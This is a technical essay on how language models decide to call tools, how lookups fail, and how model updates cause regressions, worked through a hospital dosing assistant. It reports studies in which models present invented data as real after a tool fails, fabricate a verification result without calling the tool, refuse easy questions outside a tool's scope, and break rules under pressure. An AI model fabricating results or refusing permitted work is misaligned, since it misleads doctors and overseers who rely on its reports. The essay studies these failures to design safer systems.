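An early way to train a model to make this decision came from Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*. They wanted the model to learn when to call a tool without people labelling examples. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and ordinary web text:

1. The model inserts possible calls into the text, such as "Calculator(735 / 499)" just before the number 1.47.
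2. Software runs each call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the next few words easier to predict.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on the text with the remaining calls in place.

The filter measures the loss on the text that follows position i:

Lᵢ(z) = −Σ w₍ⱼ₋ᵢ₎ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over every j from i onwards

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, and z is extra text that the model sees first. The weights w shrink with distance and reach zero after five tokens, so the result has to be useful close to where it appears. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss when z is empty or when it contains the call without a result, whichever is lower. The filter keeps the call if

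L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a set margin. Without the comparison to the bare call, a call could pass just because the question in it hints at the answer. The filter also tends to drop calls for facts the model already knows, since the result then does little to improve the prediction.

Dividing 735 by 499 lowered the loss by 1.59. Another call divided 85 by 23 in a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", which was the wrong calculation and raised the loss slightly. The filter also makes mistakes. In an advertisement, a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned a 1971 pop song but still lowered the loss by 0.92. Useful calls were also rare, with more than a million documents yielding only a few thousand for the calculator.

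On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer got 29.4% right, compared with 5.2% for GPT-J. It called tools often partly because of its training and partly because the software started a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens. On the factual sentences of T-REx, this rule led to calls for 98.1% of the questions, compared with 40.3% when the marker had to be the most likely token. The filter that selected calls for the training data also did not account for how much computation a call takes.

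### A simple error model

Five probabilities describe what can go wrong when the assistant answers a question about a threshold:

- r is the chance that the model calls the tool.
- t is the chance that it writes a correct query.
- s is the chance that the store returns the right value for a correct query.
- u is the chance that the model reports that value faithfully.
- m is the chance that the model is right from memory when it makes no call.

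The share of correct answers is then

accuracy = r·t·s·u + (1 − r)·m = m + r·(t·s·u − m)

The second form shows that calling the tool more often helps only if t·s·u is greater than m. A model that already answers nearly every question correctly without the tool gains little from a lookup and may lose accuracy.

Suppose that r = 0.98, t = 0.97, s = 0.995, u = 0.99 and m = 0.80. These values are invented.

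| Design | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| The model routes, writes the query and reports the result | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.995 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.80 | 0.952 |
| Code fixes the route | 0.97 × 0.995 × 0.99 | 0.955 |
| Code fixes the route and copies the result | 0.97 × 0.995 | 0.965 |
| Code also writes the query | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With these values, fixing the route adds little because the model already calls the tool 98% of the time. The query causes the most errors, so the hospital would gain most by having code fill it in from the patient's record.

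The formula assumes that the steps fail independently and that m is the same whether or not the language model decides to call a tool. Real systems break both assumptions. A confusingly worded question may make the model more likely both to skip the call and to answer wrongly from memory. Toolformer, by contrast, tended to call a tool when its memory was weak. It called one for 40.3% of the T-REx questions and got 53.0% of those right and 44.3% of the rest, or 47.8% overall. With calls switched off, it got only 34.9% of all the questions right. Using 34.9% for m would have predicted 42.2% overall, because it ignores this tendency.

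### Missed and needless calls

Recent models usually call a tool when a question plainly needs it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave 500 such questions to six models, which called the tool for 85.8% to 100% of them. Accuracy varied much more, from 35.0% to 98.6%. Llama 3.3 70B scored lowest even though it called the tool every time, so all its errors came after it had decided to make the call.

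Small models miss more tool calls. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) counts a call as necessary only if the model being tested needs it. On arithmetic, the rate of missed calls was 14.5% for Qwen3-4B, 30.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3-8B instead made needless calls, at a rate of 38.2%, but on a set of factual questions it missed more calls than it made needlessly. A hospital therefore can't measure r on one kind of question and assume it holds for another.

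Even leading models often call tools they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, top models still called one 19.8% of the time on average. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes an intermediate version of a small Tamil model that called a tool for 176 of 209 messages that needed none, and searched Wikipedia for "hi".

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompting a model to make fewer tool calls also suppressed necessary calls on hard tasks. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason before acting lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the call instead of writing a valid one.

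For a strong model, always calling may not help much either. On the questions drawn from chats, Wu and colleagues got these scores from GPT-5.5:

| How GPT-5.5 used web search | Share of questions with a search | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.85 |
| Always | 100% | 0.86 |
| When it chose to | 32% | 0.85 |
| Best choice for each question, made in hindsight | 39% | 0.94 |

Searching improved some answers and made others worse, so the average barely changed. The 0.94 overstates what better routing could achieve, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and picking the better of two scores raises the average even if searching has no effect.

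A tool can also lower m just by being available. Paturi and colleagues asked the six models easy questions outside the tool's function, such as the capital of Australia. The models got 98.2% right without a tool, but only 63.5% with a related but unnecessary tool in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It could name an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool it replied that it could provide only weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast was unaffected.

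If a hospital adds a dosing tool, its assistant might stop explaining what creatinine is. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but such instructions also led models to skip some necessary tool calls.

### Errors in the query

A model can fill in a tool call with wrong values, leave out a field or invent one. To reduce such errors, Roth, Hidey and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Agents*, split the work between two models. A large model, GPT-4o, decides what to do and describes the call in plain language. A small model, fine-tuned on the available tools, turns the description into a correctly formatted call.

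In the team's tests on simulated customer service, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model writing the calls, the share of retail tasks completed rose from 37% to 45%, but the share of airline tasks completed fell from 29% to 25%. The baseline was GPT-4o using a short prompt that asked for structured output instead of its built-in tool calling, so even the retail gain may overstate the benefit. A correctly formatted call can still contain a wrong value, such as a weight in pounds entered as kilograms.

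Some assistants save notes about a user's preferences, and these can also change a query when they are irrelevant to the request. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect in eight models. Notes that the user was impatient or disliked spending money made the values in tool calls worse in all eight. The rate of degraded values was 0.38–0.83, compared with 0.05–0.12 with neutral notes. The team refined its 105 scenarios to provoke the problem, so these rates don't show how often it occurs in everyday use. The hospital could avoid the risk by keeping notes about the doctor out of the step that writes the query.

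### When tool and memory disagree

Suppose the table returns 30 and the model remembers 50. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) tested seven models for such conflicts, using well-known sets of questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to use only its memory and once telling it to use only tools. If the answers differed, they asked the model to settle the conflict.

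Tool bias is the probability that a model prefers the tool's answer when its memory is correct. Memory bias is the probability that it keeps the answer from its memory when the tool's answer is correct. The table's two columns of correct answers are calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Questions in conflict | Correct from memory | Correct with tools | Tool bias | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
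| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 76.9% | 81.4% | 41.7% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 75.2% | 81.3% | 44.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 73.9% | 70.6% | 35.8% | 37.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 54.5% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 24.5% |
| Groq's Llama 3 8B | 83.2% | 48.8% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 16.4% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 51.4% |

For the last four models, t·s·u was below m, so using tools lowered accuracy. These models probably used the tools poorly, since other models did well on the same questions. By the definitions above, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in about two out of five conflicts where one of its answers was right.

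However, the bias figures deserve little weight. The paper elsewhere describes tool bias as a share of all outputs, and its formulas don't match its written definitions. The text gives an average conflict rate of 49.8%, but the rates in the table average 39.9%. All seven models are also old now.

Newer evidence suggests that models often rely too much on tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) used software to corrupt tool results. On questions that models could answer correctly without tools, they adopted the corrupted result in 56.4% of cases for web search and 33.5% for running code. Agents adopted unrelated answers, such as a search result that gave "11" as the German chancellor, in more than one run in ten.

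Whether the model should defer to the tool depends on how likely each is to be right. With the invented values above, the lookup is right and memory wrong in 0.965 × 0.20 = 19.3% of cases, while memory is right and the lookup wrong in 0.035 × 0.80 = 2.8%. When only one of them is right, it is the lookup 87% of the time. A rule of always using the table's value is therefore sensible here, and the software could log each disagreement for a pharmacist to review. The same rule could do harm with an unreliable web search.

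### Reporting a failed lookup

A lookup can also return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool call fail. The model misreported what had happened in 14.1% of cases, nearly always by presenting an invented value or corrupted data as genuine.

The misreporting rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled the failure. The model never misreported a failure when the result carried the status "error", but did so in 45.3% of cases when the status was "ok" and the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]". Every lookup in the test failed, so the overall rate is not an estimate of 1 − u. If one lookup in a hundred failed in these ways, misreporting would affect about 0.14% of answers.

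An added instruction to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before the answer reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found a similar benefit when models followed a structured policy for reporting their evidence. Under that policy, 0.8% of responses contained fabricated detail, compared with 28.3% in the worst condition.

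The hospital can also use ordinary code to check the result before it reaches the model. If the returned threshold is not a number in a plausible range, the code replaces it with an explicit error.

Two other errors are harder to see from the model's reply. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions required Gemini 3 Flash to call a verification tool, but it made no tool calls and invented the result. A log of tool calls would expose this. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. If that code displayed a threshold of 30 as 3.0, the doctor would get the wrong number even though the table was right and the model accurately reported the text it received. Neither s nor u covers this error, so the formula would need another term. Code that copies the value directly from the database avoids both problems.

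### What a lookup costs

Every lookup adds delay. Lu and colleagues measured about a tenth of a second for retrieving passages, and an agent that searches several times has to wait for each search. Tools also use tokens. Their descriptions take up space in every prompt, even when the model makes no call, and each call adds a query for the model to write and a result for it to read.

Paid searches cost money, though often little per question. Wu and colleagues report spending $0.94 on searches and $5.80 in total when GPT-5.5 chose for itself whether to search for 500 questions. That is about 0.6 cents per search. If c is the cost of a call and V is the value of a correct answer, a call is worth making when

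(t·s·u − m) · V > c

With the invented values, a lookup raises the chance of a correct answer by about 0.155. If the lookup costs 0.6 cents, it pays for itself when a correct answer is worth more than 4 cents. For GPT-5.5, searching every time raised the score by only 0.01, so at the same price a correct answer would have to be worth about 60 cents to justify the search.

A calculator can save tokens by replacing long written reasoning. But some tasks have no tool that helps enough to justify using it. Wang and colleagues calculate that Toolformer gained 30.4 points on mathematics but lost 0.2 on questions in several languages, where its translation tool was a small language model.

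A tool can also be down. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During an outage, the assistant could answer from memory, with its 80% chance of being right, or refuse. For a dose, it should refuse and send the doctor to a pharmacist. A copy of the table on the hospital's own server would prevent many outages, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

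Memorising a fact instead of looking it up shifts most of the computation to training. It takes few extra parameters, about eight per fact in the experiments by Houliston and colleagues, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may need to be trained on a fact about 1,000 times to store it efficiently. If stating the fact takes 30 tokens, that is 30,000 tokens of training. If a lookup adds 100 tokens to each question, memorising uses fewer tokens overall only after 300 questions about that fact. The break-even point for computation is higher, because processing a token takes more computation in training than in a prompt.

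The count also restarts whenever the manufacturer revises the label or the hospital replaces the model. Doctors may ask about ibuprofen's uses thousands of times before either happens, but they are unlikely to ask about tarvoxil's threshold that often.

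## What survives a change of model

When the hospital replaces its model, tarvoxil's threshold stays in the table and the kidney formula gives the same result for the same inputs. But the new model writes the query, fills in the calculator's fields and reports the answer. Any of these steps can get worse, even if the new model is better on average.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to this problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the earlier study found the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The test used the code exactly as the model delivered it, so stray text around a correct program could count as a failure. More recent studies track the answers to individual questions from one version to the next.

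### Average gains that hide losses

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions in July and August 2026, repeating each question 50 times per model. Of these, 500 came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (obeying exact instructions). To switch models, they changed only the model's name in the request, as a hospital would if it replaced its model and left its other software alone.

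Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 45 of 50 trials before an update and 25 of 50 after it. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably worse if the drop met two conditions:

- **It was statistically significant.** Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if the two versions were equally good at the question. Testing hundreds of questions produces some false alarms, so the team applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the questions flagged.
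- **It was large.** The share of correct answers had to fall by at least 20 percentage points.

To check the whole procedure, they pooled the 100 results for each question, randomly reassigned them to the two versions and classified the questions again, repeating this 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these shuffles, no question counted as reliably changed, so chance explains very little of what they found.

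| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
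| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. The IFBench average rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the net result of reliable gains on 34 of the 300 questions, reliable losses on 25, and many smaller changes. A hospital that looked only at the average would have accepted the update without seeing those losses.

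These rates are probably higher than a hospital would see on easy, routine questions, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They rejected better-known tests, including MMLU-Pro, because the models' results on most questions left too little room for change.

Running each test only once would have missed most of the losses. Across all nine rows, Xu and Wu had found 202 cases in which results on a question got reliably worse. When they picked one trial at random for each model and question, the answer went from right to wrong in only 87 of those cases, and in ten it went from wrong to right. The single trials showed 175 changes from right to wrong in total, and only half of these were reliable losses.

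An update can also change how much a model writes. On IFBench, the median request used 1,118 tokens with Sol, 13% more than the 992 with GPT-5.5. At the 95th percentile, usage rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613 tokens. Software with a fixed limit on reply length could therefore fail on the longest replies while typical requests still work. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in July 2026 that before Sol's launch his team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher.

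### When only the format is wrong

IFBench's checking program can score a reply in two ways. Strict scoring checks the reply as written, while loose scoring repeats each check after removing certain formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell 3.9 points, from 64.6% to 60.7%, but the loose score fell only 0.04 points and stayed just under 70%.

Nearly all of the loss came from formatting. Xu and Wu counted 771 format failures in 15,000 replies from GPT-5.5 and 1,352 in 15,000 from Sol. The number of replies that were wrong in other ways rose only from 4,528 to 4,534.

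A person might not notice a small change in the format of the replies, but it would affect software that parses them. If the new model answers the dehydration question with "No.", with a capital letter and a full stop, the dosing assistant's code records "unclear" and the decision table orders another blood test. Every patient who wasn't dehydrated would then be tested again, even though the model's answers were correct.

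The hospital could make the code ignore capitals and punctuation. It shouldn't go much further, because code that looked for the word "no" anywhere would misread "No record of fluid intake, so dehydration is possible."

A more tolerant parser would not have helped with the other loss in the same update. On Omni-MATH hard, format failures dropped from 26 to zero, but the score still fell by 4.1 points because Sol got more of the mathematics wrong.

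### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old model answered correctly and the new model answers wrongly. The negative flip rate is usually

negative flips ÷ items the old model answered correctly

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured this rate for six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One update replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and the paper compared the two on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The counts for the first row of the table below come from the paper, and the approximate figures follow from the 2.1-point rise in accuracy.

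| | Qwen3 right | Qwen3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Qwen2.5 wrong | about 428 | about 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | about 1,308 | about 1,692 | 3,000 |

The negative flip rate is 365 ÷ 1,245 = 29.3%. The new model missed more than a quarter of the questions the old model had answered correctly, but it still scored higher because it correctly answered about 428 that the old model had gotten wrong.

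Both models answered each question once, without written reasoning, and each got fewer than half right. Many of the old model's correct answers were probably close to guesses, which can easily become wrong after an update. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the same update made only 31 of 1,196 correct answers wrong, or 2.6%.

### Can anything predict a flip?

If software could detect which answers had probably flipped, it could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs. Some came from one model, such as low confidence in its answer, and others from comparing the two versions, such as how much the update changed the probability of a given piece of text.

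They measured each sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly. In daily use, though, nobody knows which questions those are. Across all questions, the score fell to 0.59 to 0.63, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong.

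Comparing the versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics, but no sign worked for every task and update. In three cases, the team also used a comparison of the two versions to rank questions by risk, then sent the riskiest 10% back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one case, left it unchanged in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third. The old model corrected some flips but also brought back mistakes that the new model had fixed.

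These methods need the model's internal values, which closed models rarely expose. Sending questions back to the old model also requires keeping it running.

### The same judgement from a newer model

A model's answers can change between versions even when its task is narrow. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied a task similar to the dehydration question. A model reads a search query and a passage, then grades the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed, changed the model and compared its grades with human ones.

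The same update could improve grading with one prompt and worsen it with another. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement with the human grades on the 2019 test set fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a prompt that asked for a grade directly, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that had the model rate the passage against a list of questions.

With the first prompt, that update lost close to half of the older model's correct judgements, or 28.0% of all judgements. Yu and colleagues report the 28.0% as a share of the correct judgements, but their accuracy figures rule this out. The older model was right at most 60.3% of the time, so losing 28.0% of its correct judgements would lower accuracy by at most 16.9 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points on both test sets. At the other extreme, only 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8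 Flash, so some updates are much safer than others.

Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the regressions in its own model family, and the team checked 50 of them by hand. With the direct prompt, the most common problem (31.3%) was giving too much weight to a single keyword or aspect. With the list of questions, 18.3% of regressions had sound written reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

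Each judgement came from one run at temperature zero. Repeating the Gemini runs gave stable averages, but individual grades may still have varied, so some of the regressions may be random variation.

### Tool calls and formats

In a small test from April 2026, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models and ran each prompt three to five times by hand in the web interface. Code for logins and database queries stayed fairly stable, but results varied more on tasks that required structured output. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The team reports no failure rates, and there were too few runs to tell whether the differences came from the model version or from chance.

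Models also differ in the tools they tend to call. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times in published test logs, although the software had not defined that tool. The model makes this call whenever it edits a file. A hospital's new model might try to call a tool from its training instead of the hospital's lookup.

The wording of a tool's description can matter more for one model than for another. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports that Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of attempts at one set of tasks, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 79%, 87% and 87%. A description that a team has tuned for its current model may therefore work poorly with the next.

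The best format for a tool call also varies between models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calls written as structured records with calls written as program code. Code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 10.6 points, but three of the 14 models did worse with it.

Those three studies compare different models, descriptions or formats, not successive versions of a model inside one system. *AgentSPEX* (2026) comes closer because it reports scores for two programming agents, each run on Claude Opus 4.5 and then on Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, one agent's score fell from 76.8% to 75.6% and the other's from 78.0% to 71.2%. The software around a model therefore seems to affect how much the score falls after an update. The paper attributes the drops to designs that mix prompts with control code, but it is promoting a rival design, and two agents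 are too few to establish the cause.

### What stays the same outside the model

Replacing the model does not change records in a table, formulas in code, rules in a policy engine or past log entries. The new model may word queries, choose tools, format arguments and interpret results differently.

With the previous section's invented values, the system was right 96.5% of the time when the model wrote only the query. If the new model writes 90% of queries correctly instead of 97%, accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.995 = 89.6%, even though the table is unchanged. If code also writes the query, accuracy stays at 99.5% with either model.

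Some outside stores also depend on a model, because a model wrote or indexed them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B turn 48 invented histories into stored memories. Each model then answered questions from its own store and from the other model's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

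Changing the model that wrote the store altered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points when the store held facts in a fixed schema. With free-text notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 points when the models were swapped in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%, which may explain much of the difference. A planned test that averaged both directions did not show a loss above the team's five-point threshold.

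The new model can't recover what the old one left out of its notes. Rewriting the notes without the original history didn't restore 90% of the new model's normal performance in any of the 48 cases. Rewriting them with the history reached that level in 34 of 48 cases when switching models in one direction. If the hospital's assistant keeps patient summaries, the hospital should therefore also keep the documents they were based on.

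A search index can fail without an error message when its embedding model changes. The embedding model converts each passage into a vector so that the system can search by meaning, and vectors from two versions of the model aren't comparable. Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model from version 1.0 to 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of the same length, so the software accepted a mixture of the two. Rebuilding the whole index raised accuracy by 11.90 points, but rebuilding half of it raised accuracy by only 4.96 points.

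Logs survive as records, but they may be a poor guide to what is normal for the new model. If the old model triggered five refused orders a day, ten might have signalled a fault, but ten could be normal for the new one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes discarding such baselines whenever the model version changes and suspending the agent until it has passed validation again.

### What a direct comparison would need

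The benchmark studies by Xu and Wu, by Sheng and Lu, and by Yu and colleagues test models alone, without facts, calculations or rules kept outside them. They show that updates cause losses, but they don't test whether separation prevents those losses. Goyal and Ray test a store, but they change the model that wrote it and keep the model that reads it fixed. Microsoft's model swap showed only that the required sections were still present.

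A direct comparison would need two systems that do the same job. One would rely on the model for facts, arithmetic and limits, while the other would keep these outside. Engineers would tune both with equal effort for the old model, then replace the model in each and change nothing else. The result of interest would be

benefit of separation = L_model − L_separated

where L is the share of questions that become reliably worse after the update. Each question would need many trials, and the researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several updates, since one could be unusually easy or hard.

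They would also need to count a withheld answer as a failure, or the separated system could look stable by refusing difficult questions. By logging every query, argument and result, they could find where each loss began. They should also record how many hours engineers need to repair each system. Separation might save work even if it prevented few losses, because a failed query is easier to trace than a wrong sentence.

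### An upgrade procedure

Until such a comparison exists, a hospital has to test each update on its own system. The main tool is the contract test, a fixed check that a component's format and behaviour still match what the components connected to it require. The dosing assistant needs one wherever the model exchanges information with other software.

| Interface | What a new model might do | Contract test |
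|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Answer from memory or call a tool that doesn't exist | A dosing question leads to a call to the right lookup |
| Query | Search for "tarvoxil 50 mg tablets" instead of "tarvoxil" | The query matches exactly one row, for the right drug |
| Arguments | Give a weight without its unit | The call contains the known weight and a permitted unit |
| Bounded judgement | Write "No." instead of "no" | The answer is a permitted word and is right for the test notes |
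| Reading of the result | Change the threshold or ignore an error | The reply gives the returned value, or reports that the lookup failed |

A format check alone can miss changes in the arguments a model gives a tool. Badagi and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an updated model still calls the right tool but interprets relative dates differently. They recommend testing the choice of tool separately from its arguments. In the hospital, such a change could lead the model to request the wrong result for "yesterday's blood test".

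The tests must also check what the model does. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the same rules and stored memories. All three generated statements that they would comply, but under pressure some broke the rules more often than others.

A hospital could handle an update as follows:

1. **Pin the version.** Request a specific, dated version of the model if the vendor offers one, and log its name with every answer. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this for industrial control systems.
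2. **Freeze the rest.** Keep the prompts, table, index and code as they are during the first comparison.
3. **Run the contract tests.** Include every prompt in the system, the most dangerous cases and any fault that engineers once fixed by rewording a prompt, because the fix may not work with the new model.
4. **Repeat and compare.** Run each case many times on both models and compare the results case by case.
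5. **Apply limits set in advance.** Chishti and colleagues suggest a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, such as 100% for format. For the hospital, a single reliable loss on a maximum dose should block the update, whatever the average.
6. **Release in stages.** Run the new model on copies of real questions while doctors still see the old model's answers. Then give the new model a small share of the questions, and increase that share if the results hold up.
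7. **Keep a way back.** Store the old model's name, prompts and settings together, so that staff can restore them in one step.

The number of repeats depends on the faults the hospital wants to catch. If a fault appears in a fraction q of the replies to a test case, the chance that k trials all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If a fault appears in one reply out of ten, a single trial has a 90% chance of missing it, 20 trials have a 12% chance and 50 trials have a 0.5% chance. Running 200 cases 50 times on each of two models takes 20,000 requests, so the hospital might run all 50 trials only for cases that could harm a patient.

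Staged release is slow to reveal rare faults. Suppose doctors ask 200 dosing questions a day and the new model gets 5% of them, or ten a day. If a fault affects one question in a hundred, the model would have to answer about 300 questions, which would take 30 days, for the fault to have a 95% chance of appearing. If the model ran on copies of all 200 daily questions instead, it would reach 300 in less than two days.

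Pinning also has limits. According to Chishti and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that server faults, including a routing error that hit up to 16% of requests, had affected Claude Sonnet 4 while the interface stayed the same. The hospital should therefore keep running its tests after release. Badagi and colleagues recommend running them at least daily and investigating if a prompt's score falls by more than 5% in a week. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends repeating them after a change to the prompts or the search ranking, or a major change to the documents.

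The hospital can roll back only until the vendor shuts the old model down, so it should start testing as soon as it learns the shutdown date. It also needs to know what the new model has written, because after a rollback the old model will have to read any free-text notes the new one added to patients' records. Goyal and Ray's results suggest that reading them can change the old model's answers.

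## Who verifies the store and keeps it correct

A database returns whatever was entered, including mistakes. Suppose a pharmacist enters tarvoxil's kidney threshold as 13 instead of 30. Code then copies 13 into every dosing record, and the decision table assigns the full dose to patients whose clearance is between 13 and 30. The policy engine allows these orders because each dose is below the maximum. Replacing the language model doesn't help, because the error is in the database.

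The error model for lookups put the chance that the store returns the right value at 99.5%, but the errors cluster by drug. If 0.5% of the thresholds for 5,000 drugs are wrong, every answer about those 25 drugs is wrong. Asking again or having three models vote doesn't help, because every lookup returns the same wrong number. Correcting one row, though, fixes every later answer about that drug.

### What hand-built stores cost

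An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules people have written from a specialist's knowledge. The computer manufacturer DEC used one called XCON to turn a customer's requirements into the specification for a VAX computer. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

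*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed well enough, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

Cyc was a much larger attempt. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over 40 years, and judges the project a failure. That is just under $7 a rule. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start to learn by reading once it held enough knowledge, according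 to the extract from Liu's essay in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). But each new customer still meant more manual work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes staff interviewing a client's experts and reading its documents to add the information to Cyc.

Language models remove much of this labour. A model has learned from its training text that people eat while awake, so the hospital needs to store only what is exact or likely to change. A model can also draft the entries. The Cornell team used one to extract a database of 54.6 million entries, nearly twice as many as Cyc has.

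The labor needed for checking has not fallen as much. At two minutes per entry, comparing those 54.6 million entries with their sources would take about 1,000 person-years, half the total labor that went into Cyc. A hospital with 5,000 drugs and 20 facts on each would need about two person-years for a first check. If half the entries then changed every year, as XCON's rules did, checking the changes would be a full-time job for one person.

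### A record for one threshold

To avoid repeating checks, the hospital needs to know what each one covered. Each entry should therefore carry its provenance, the record of where the value came from, who or what checked it, when, and how it was transformed. For tarvoxil it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 30 |
| Unit and quantity | mL/min, creatinine clearance by the Cockcroft–Gault formula |
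| Source | Tarvoxil label, edition 7, section on kidney disease, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Valid | From 1 September 2026 until a later edition replaces it |
| Drafted by | A language model (name and version), from the PDF |
| Checked by | The renal pharmacist, by name, on 28 August 2026 |
| Check performed | Compared the value, the unit and the word "below" with the label, and ran test patients with clearances of 29, 30 and 31 |
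| Replaces | 50 mL/min, from edition 6 |

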